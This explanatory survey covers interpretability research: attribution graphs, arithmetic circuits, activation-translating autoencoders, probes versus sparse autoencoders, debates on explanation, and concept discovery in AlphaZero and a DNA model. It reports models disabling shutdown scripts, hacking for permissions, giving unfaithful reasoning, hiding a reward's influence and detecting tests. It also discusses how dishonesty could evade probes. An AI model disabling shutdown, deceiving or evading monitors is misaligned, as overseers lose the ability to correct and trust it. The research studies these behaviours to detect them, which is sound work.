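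5. Intervene on the original model. The researchers suppress a group of features and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the error terms force the agreement in step 2, even if the replacement reaches the output by a different route. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same features in a patched replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly after that. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for a long chain of effects.

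Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples all come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention causes many of the failures. In one example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the letter before the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that most needs explaining. Error terms cause other failures. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

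Addition is about the easiest case for checking what a feature represents, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature is active. They had first labelled the features by looking at ordinary text, and the plots showed that many of those labels were wrong. For instance, they had labelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. There is no such plot for features about harmful requests or unfamiliar names, so their labels deserve less confidence.

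The designers of the method also assumed that neurons often serve several unrelated functions, which Cammarata now disputes. Researchers can draw the same kind of graph with neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than features on every measure they used. Outsiders can make such comparisons on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public library for building these graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

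### Helices and heuristics

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a quite different account of arithmetic in language models in 2025. They found that models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's distance along the spring gives its size. Its position around the coil repeats at fixed intervals, and there are separate coils for intervals of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model can then add by rotating around these coils, like the small network that adds on a clock with 113 hours.

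On the coil that repeats every 10, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the coil that repeats every 100, the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this second coil, so it gives a rough size and another coil has to determine the exact answer, as in the clock network.

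Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, individual neurons implement crude rules, such as favouring answers that end in 5 or answers around 50, and the model gives the right answer because it satisfies the most rules. Ameisen and colleagues found many rules of this kind in Claude. They also found that simple rules about the inputs feed into more precise rules about the sum, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics".

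The two accounts mostly describe different levels, with the helix describing how a model stores numbers and the heuristics describing what its neurons do with them. A neuron that is active only near the top of a wave that repeats every 10 in effect responds to numbers with one particular last digit. Claude's two paths fit this picture, since they look like precise and imprecise versions of adding by turning.

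Keeping only the helix preserved much, but not all, of the performance of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. Some of Claude's features detect numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, and no simple combination of waves describes those features. A model that adds by turning should be about equally good at all unusual sums, while one that relies on a collection of rules could fail on those for which it has no rule.

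### What the model wrote about its method

Claude might have carried the 1 when the question was in plain English, so Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the conversation in which they asked it for an explanation. The second graph contained the same two paths. Claude's explanation of how it reached 95 was therefore wrong, except that it does look up 6 and 9 together.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, regardless of which circuit produced them. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people write about carrying. Its explanation is a good account of how someone could add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe how Claude did it.

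The opposite mismatch also occurs. The language models Vafa's team tested on orbits could all have written out Newton's law, but their predictions did not follow it. A model's ability to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that it uses the rule, just as failing to state one is poor evidence that it has no general method. A teacher who hears a pupil describe carrying can usually assume that the pupil carries. With a language model, we can test the method by giving it new sums, but we can check its description of the method only by examining its internal computation.

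Claude gave its explanation of 36 + 59 after it had answered. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning could be part of the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples:

- To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so.
- To find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think it guessed, though they can't exclude a calculation that their method missed.
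- In the third example, a user asked for five times the same cosine and said that he had got 4. The model worked backwards from his answer. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, which supports this reading of the third example. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning in the cosine problem always arrived at the new suggestion, but in the square-root problem it always arrived at 8 for the square root of 64. The three examples show that a neat derivation can look the same whether or not the model used it, but they can't show how often written reasoning is unfaithful, and the researchers chose them knowing roughly what they would find.

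### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later study from Anthropic, suggests why a model can use information without being able to report it. The researchers looked for the parts of a model's activations that it is ready to put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, either next or later in the text, averaging over a thousand prompts. They use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

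Researchers tested whether a model's reports depend on the J-space by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside, and swapped one part at a time for the matching part of another concept. The part inside made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside.

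Another experiment is closer to the case of 36 + 59. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Changing any count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and the model answered 46. The same change now made it answer 65. The model had used the length while writing, but it moved the number into the reportable part of its activations only when a question required it.

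Arithmetic seems to use both kinds of processing. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its J-space at successively later layers. A model may therefore be able to report the result of each step even if it can't report how it did each addition. That would explain the answer about carrying, but the evidence about numbers is mixed, because swapping one number word for another in the J-space often failed to change the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that their method may pick out the wrong directions for those numbers.

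The study also gives a reason not to dismiss written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model got much worse at answering school mathematics problems directly, but it kept much of its performance if it wrote out the steps first. The written steps apparently replaced some of the computation that the model would otherwise have done internally. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the new contents of the J-space mostly reversed the improvement.

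The paper borrows its central idea from a theory of human consciousness, in which a small amount of information becomes available to the whole brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's team changed the paper partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and their findings about the model's reports don't depend on whether it does.

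### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can train a copy of the model to describe its activations, instead of asking the model to explain itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. The first turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs. The second is trained to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone.

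The researchers score the pair of translators by the R² of the rebuilt activations, which reached 0.6 to 0.8. By contrast, nothing in Claude's training tested accounts like its description of carrying against its activations.

But the test rewards text that helps rebuild the activations, whether or not the text is true. The translators' output often includes made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one translator named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the score improved. Removing a true claim usually damaged the rebuilt activations more than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims.

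Those checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model is working out are harder to check, and there is reason to be careful with them. Before the main training, the first copy practised on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The translator therefore started out imitating guesses, and because it is a full language model, it may also infer something plausible that the activations don't contain.

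The researchers recommend using the translations to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means. In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an addition problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem and that it drew on them more strongly than on the tool's result. The translations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the conflict without having planned to hide it.

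In another test, the researchers asked the same model for a random odd number, but told it in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without those instructions it always gave an odd number, which shows that the reward influenced it. The researchers then edited the translation so that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt the activations from the edited text, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the change. This produced odd answers more often than a random push did, so the translation had evidently captured something the model was using. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

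They also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had translations that mentioned a test, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned one in its own writing. The same was true of the translations for 2 out of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent), but both were about designing tests. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of transcripts whose translations mentioned a test, or left it unchanged, on all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it.

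On one evaluation, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the translations mentioned a test less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers had translated only 50 tokens from each response, which could be thousands of tokens long, and had mostly missed the passages that explicitly mentioned a test.

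## A research team that stopped trying to explain whole networks

In 2025, Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. Sonnet had become much better at detecting tests, and when it detected one, it took the most ethical action available.

To find out how Sonnet would behave if it didn't think it was being tested, Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. They subtracted one list of activations from the other to get a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. When they subtracted this vector, Sonnet misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

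The method worked even though nobody had explained how Sonnet recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, uses it as the main example of why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda's earlier study of the addition network had been one of the clearest successes of that approach.

### Why the team changed course

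In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them. By the end of 2025 the team was disappointed with the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. Autoencoders still could not reconstruct a model's activations exactly, and the error showed no sign of going away. When researchers ablated one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which hid what the ablated part had been doing. Models had also begun to work as agents over many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results, so there was far more computation to explain.

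The team suspects that networks have some clear structure behind the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability had made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest. The team thinks most researchers would now achieve more by working on specific problems in current models, though it doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

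The team starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. It calls this goal a North Star. Since nobody can study future models yet, the team then chooses a proxy task, which can be measured on a current model and tracks progress towards the goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading what the model wrote, and to build something complicated only if those fail.

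One investigation used only simple methods. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this behaviour, which looks like self-preservation, came from confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and let the shutdown happen. When the team changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

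Written reasoning can be unfaithful, so it would be weak evidence alone. Changing the prompt gave much better evidence because it was an intervention, and it showed what the behaviour depended on. By Woodward's standard this is a causal explanation, although it leaves out what happens between the prompt and the behaviour. The team had given up on complete mechanistic explanations, but it could still explain the behaviour. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of the programming-focused Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

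The team's later work continues in this style. In 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues reported that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. They also reported another causal finding that doesn't require identifying a circuit: most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

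### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda recalls that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of that year, they tried to improve the autoencoders' scores for rebuilding activations from a few features. He doesn't think he learned much from this, because it was unclear what a better score would let anyone do.

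Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team therefore tested the autoencoders on a practical task, recognising when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They published the results in March 2025. The chatbot was Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. They compared two kinds of classifier, both using activations from the model's twentieth layer. One was an ordinary linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations, and the other was a weighted sum of a few autoencoder features, sometimes only one.

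The researchers expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar requests. A weighted sum of thousands of activations can easily fit accidental patterns in the training data. A few meaningful features, perhaps for danger or violence, should capture what makes a request harmful and so still work in new conditions.

The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful requests innocent while keeping all their words, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. For the out-of-distribution test, they used 3,850 examples from other collections, with new jailbreaks and ways of making a request innocent.

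The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training examples. About 20 features together did very well on familiar requests but worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

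Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder had lost information. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It scored almost the same as the original probe on familiar requests but up to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. That is a large drop from a score so near the top of the scale. The original probe ranks about one pair of requests in 1,000 the wrong way round, while a probe that scores 0.048 lower gets about one pair in 20 wrong.

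Smith and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features would not favour the meaningful ones.

The researchers studied one concept in one model and had thousands of labelled examples. They did not test whether Gemma uses the direction the probe found, or whether either classifier would work on a model that was hiding something. They also did not compare how well the methods find things nobody had thought to look for, which Nanda thinks autoencoders are good at.

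The autoencoder did find something of this kind while the researchers were preparing the data. In an early version of the data, one of the autoencoder's best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks, a shortcut like the stray marks on the cancer scans. The researchers corrected the data before the main comparison, so the autoencoder probably contributed to the linear probe's success on unfamiliar requests, even though the probe beat it.

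Kantamneni and colleagues reached similar conclusions on many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods also found the same kinds of problem in the data as autoencoders did. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but promising results kept disappearing when they compared autoencoders with a stronger method.

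*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear probe, too, can be perfect in training and still fail on new combinations of concepts if the network stores those concepts in superposition. In the earlier example of five features in two neurons, a probe that detects cats with a threshold of 0.5 is right about every picture of a single thing. But a cat in a boat scores 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the probe misses the cat.

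No method could recover both from only two neurons, but with more dimensions a nonlinear method can untangle combinations that a weighted sum cannot. For n concepts with k active at once, the number of dimensions needed is roughly

nonlinear method: k ln(n/k)

weighted sum: (k²/ln k) × ln(n/k)

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical language model has about 4,000, enough for the first but not the second. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

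Autoencoders failed in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, even though they are nonlinear and might seem well suited to the job. The researchers traced the failures mainly to the directions the autoencoders learned for their features, many of which were badly wrong. With the correct directions, a slower method that works out each input's features from scratch recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. With directions learned from data, that method beat plain probing on a tiny language model, Pythia-70M, and beat a common type of autoencoder on all eight datasets tested with the larger Gemma 2 2B. The poor results of 2025 may therefore come from how researchers trained autoencoders, and the idea of splitting activations into features could still be sound.

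### Doubts about the goal itself

Some critics think that full mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something much smaller. They conclude that an explanation short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

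The addition network fits this argument well, since five frequencies describe it and one line of code could replace it. But the comparison with weather also shows the argument's limits. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, yet they can use a causal theory of pressure, heat and moisture to work out what would happen in conditions they have never seen. A network's size is a reason not to explain every weight, but it does not rule out a coarser explanation.

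Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves want research at a coarser level. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken it. The steering vector for Sonnet is a tool of this kind. They would consider the research successful if it got a model to meet a chosen safety objective, even if nobody could explain the model neuron by neuron. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for publicly announcing his change of course.

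Hendrycks and Hiscott also list past disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's output, hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tested it on a different set of sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns on a decade of such work to be "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that the discovery of induction heads, small circuits that continue a repeated pattern, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer.

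### The defence of full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the opposite case in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably catch most kinds of problem in a model, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thinks this requires looking inside the model because outward behaviour can hide deception. He compares ordinary testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools.

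Amodei describes his goal as detection, so good probes could in principle meet it without explaining anything. But it is hard to see where the labelled examples would come from. Smith and colleagues had thousands of harmful requests, but nobody has a comparable collection of cases in which a capable model secretly deceived people for its own ends. The pneumonia researchers had a similar gap in their records. Google DeepMind's team recognises the danger that a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test built from them and miss strategic deception completely.

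Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days after the DeepMind team's announcement. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. With future models in mind, he also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have some idea of which changes will break it, while a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. This argument draws on two of the general benefits claimed for explanation, that it carries over to new conditions and that it shows when to distrust a prediction.

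Gao also thinks ambitious work can be held to strict tests. One test replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, as Tigges and colleagues later did for single neurons. Another ablates everything outside a proposed circuit. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that can be devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain how a model completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his team trained new models to be easy to explain, while the earlier researchers had to work with an existing one. Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1,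 the first of OpenAI's GPT models, and to learn from it how to build larger ones.

One reply to his essay argued that full understanding is impossible even for a single question about a model, because being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could change it. The short proofs about small transformers gave weak guarantees for much the same reason. If researchers accept strong but imperfect evidence, Gao and Nanda differ only in degree. In publicity for an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, the suggested aim is to pick up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and use other methods to fill the gaps. That would be very useful if the gaps were random, but much less useful if dangerous thoughts were more likely to be missed.

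Other critics worry about how task scores will affect the field. Looking inside a model is slow and expensive, and if such research must beat less expensive methods to continue, only projects that improve a score will continue, even if they teach nobody anything. For example, the steering vector for Sonnet did better than sparse autoencoders but revealed little about how the model recognises a test. Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind essay, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be useful for.

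The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team also says proxy tasks don't have to be narrow, because researchers can test understanding directly by training a hidden goal into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it, or by predicting the effect of an intervention before trying it. This answer works well for projects that already have a hypothesis, but less well for open-ended work on toy models. The team holds that work to a higher standard because a toy model's quirks may not carry over to larger models, and Nanda's study of the addition network would have had to meet that standard.

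### Detecting, steering and explaining

A probe also predicts from associations. The one for harmful requests learned that certain activations go with certain labels, much as the pneumonia model learned that certain patient characteristics go with survival. So interpretability researchers face the same choice between prediction and explanation.

Prediction is enough for some uses. A company that flags harmful requests for a person to check only needs to predict which requests are harmful, because the flag doesn't change what the user wanted, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. An accurate probe that takes little compute will do, provided that new requests resemble the ones its makers tested it on. Features may help to check this, since *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes using them to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

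Changing a model takes more knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos, a 2026 model that sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Using a sparse autoencoder, Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was risky and should be avoided.

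The risk features were associated with hacking only because the model had detected the danger, so they were misleading in a similar way to the asthma rule. Acting on either association would have made things worse.

Even measuring a model's behaviour can require some understanding of an intervention. The 8 per cent figure for Sonnet estimates its behaviour outside a test only if the steering vector removed its awareness of tests and nothing else. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, but doubts it. In Mythos, suppressing test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. As Astral Codex Ten points out, though, nobody knows how much of the awareness was removed. The small effect could mean that Mythos behaves much the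 same outside a test, or that it still knew it was being tested.

A detector can also stop working once people train a model against it. If a training program penalises the model whenever a probe for dishonesty fires, but dishonesty still earns higher scores on other tasks, training may move the concept to a direction that the probe doesn't read. The probe would then stop firing even though the model was still dishonest. One defender of ambitious work argues that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and that researchers who understood the cause of the dishonesty could correct that cause directly. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, similarly hopes to design models intentionally, and has a commercial interest in showing that this is possible.

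Nanda also thinks explanation is needed after a detector has flagged a problem. Suppose a company catches its model putting a serious security hole into the code that monitors it. The company then has to decide whether to correct a prompt, retrain the model or withdraw it. The right choice depends on whether the model was confused, as Gemini was about the shutdown, or was trying to escape monitoring. Nanda doubts that anyone will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

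## Learning about chess and disease by explaining a model

Interpretability researchers mostly explain a model to predict what it will do. But some models are better at their task than any person, and explaining one might also teach people about the task. Researchers have tried this with a chess program and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched up to 12 moves ahead using algorithms its designers had written (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), so there would have been little to discover inside it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player, and nobody had written down what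 it learned.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they picked positions where two versions of slightly different strength chose different moves.

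In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a v that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ is the list for a rejected line. Such a v measures something that the chosen plan has more of all the way along. For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way. Among the directions that qualified, the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most of the entries to zero.

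This method produces many candidates. Some are ideas that players already know, and others apply only to the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

The first test was whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate, the researchers found other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They chose a version that initially agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20 per cent of the moves. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a small set of examples brought it to a level that ordinary training would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

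The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, using its own games for one set of directions and grandmasters' games for another. They kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt v more accurately. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

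The novelty filter measures what grandmasters play, which can differ from what they know. A player might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The two sets of games also differed less than one might expect. In one of the layers the researchers searched, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions and the human games had 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent.

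Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar hint in a different chess network. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they contain better ones than the human ideas.

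One of the AlphaZero puzzles illustrates what the method found. AlphaZero, playing White, develops a bishop to g5 instead of e3, the natural square. This provokes Black into attacking the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. Here the trade leaves White better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and it would lose if the pawn had not moved to h6.

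### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the concepts on four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried about four puzzles per concept without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

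| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3, so the evidence of a real improvement is weaker than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

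Even with a bigger sample, the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time, but they can't rule it out. They had addressed the same problem in the student network by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts would be much stronger if another group had spent as long on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and improved less.

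It is also hard to say what the players learned. The researchers admit that what two puzzles for the same concept have in common may not be obvious. They drew a graph linking that concept to ones people have already named, including gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define it. A player could still have learned the concept without being able to put it into words, and the final puzzles test for this because they were new.

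### Fragments of DNA in the blood

Tom McGrath, who co-wrote the chess study, has since joined Goodfire, which has tried to learn from a medical model in a similar way. The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained it on human DNA, including methylation, the small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of this DNA came from short fragments that dying cells leave in the blood.

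Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. The training data came from the blood of 81 people. About half had a diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex. The classifier worked about as well as leading tests based on proteins in the blood, but the company didn't know what the classifier relied on.

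In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in it. The researchers could use probes to recover both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the network's last layer, but that didn't show which one affected the diagnosis. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

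Fragment length could plausibly matter because it depends partly on how cells package their DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (the units of DNA's code) wrap around each cluster and another protein holds about 20 more in place. These proteins protect the DNA from enzymes that cut it up, so the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 base pairs. DNA fragments from tumours tend to be shorter. If Alzheimer's changes how cells package their DNA or how they die, it might also change fragment lengths.

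To test this, Goodfire built a logistic regression from length alone, without the network. The researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful when they resampled the training data. They then tried the model on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. They also built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

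| Information used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This check doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder explained Pleiades correctly. Fragment length would have separated the patients from the others in the new group either way. But 25 people is a very small sample. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, ranking a single patient below all the healthy people would lower the AUC by 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap a good deal, so it is too early to say that length is the better signal.

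The combined model scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, hardly better than guessing. Goodfire interprets this as evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and doesn't reflect brain disease in general. That may be right, but a model that had learned some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably also fail on Parkinson's data.

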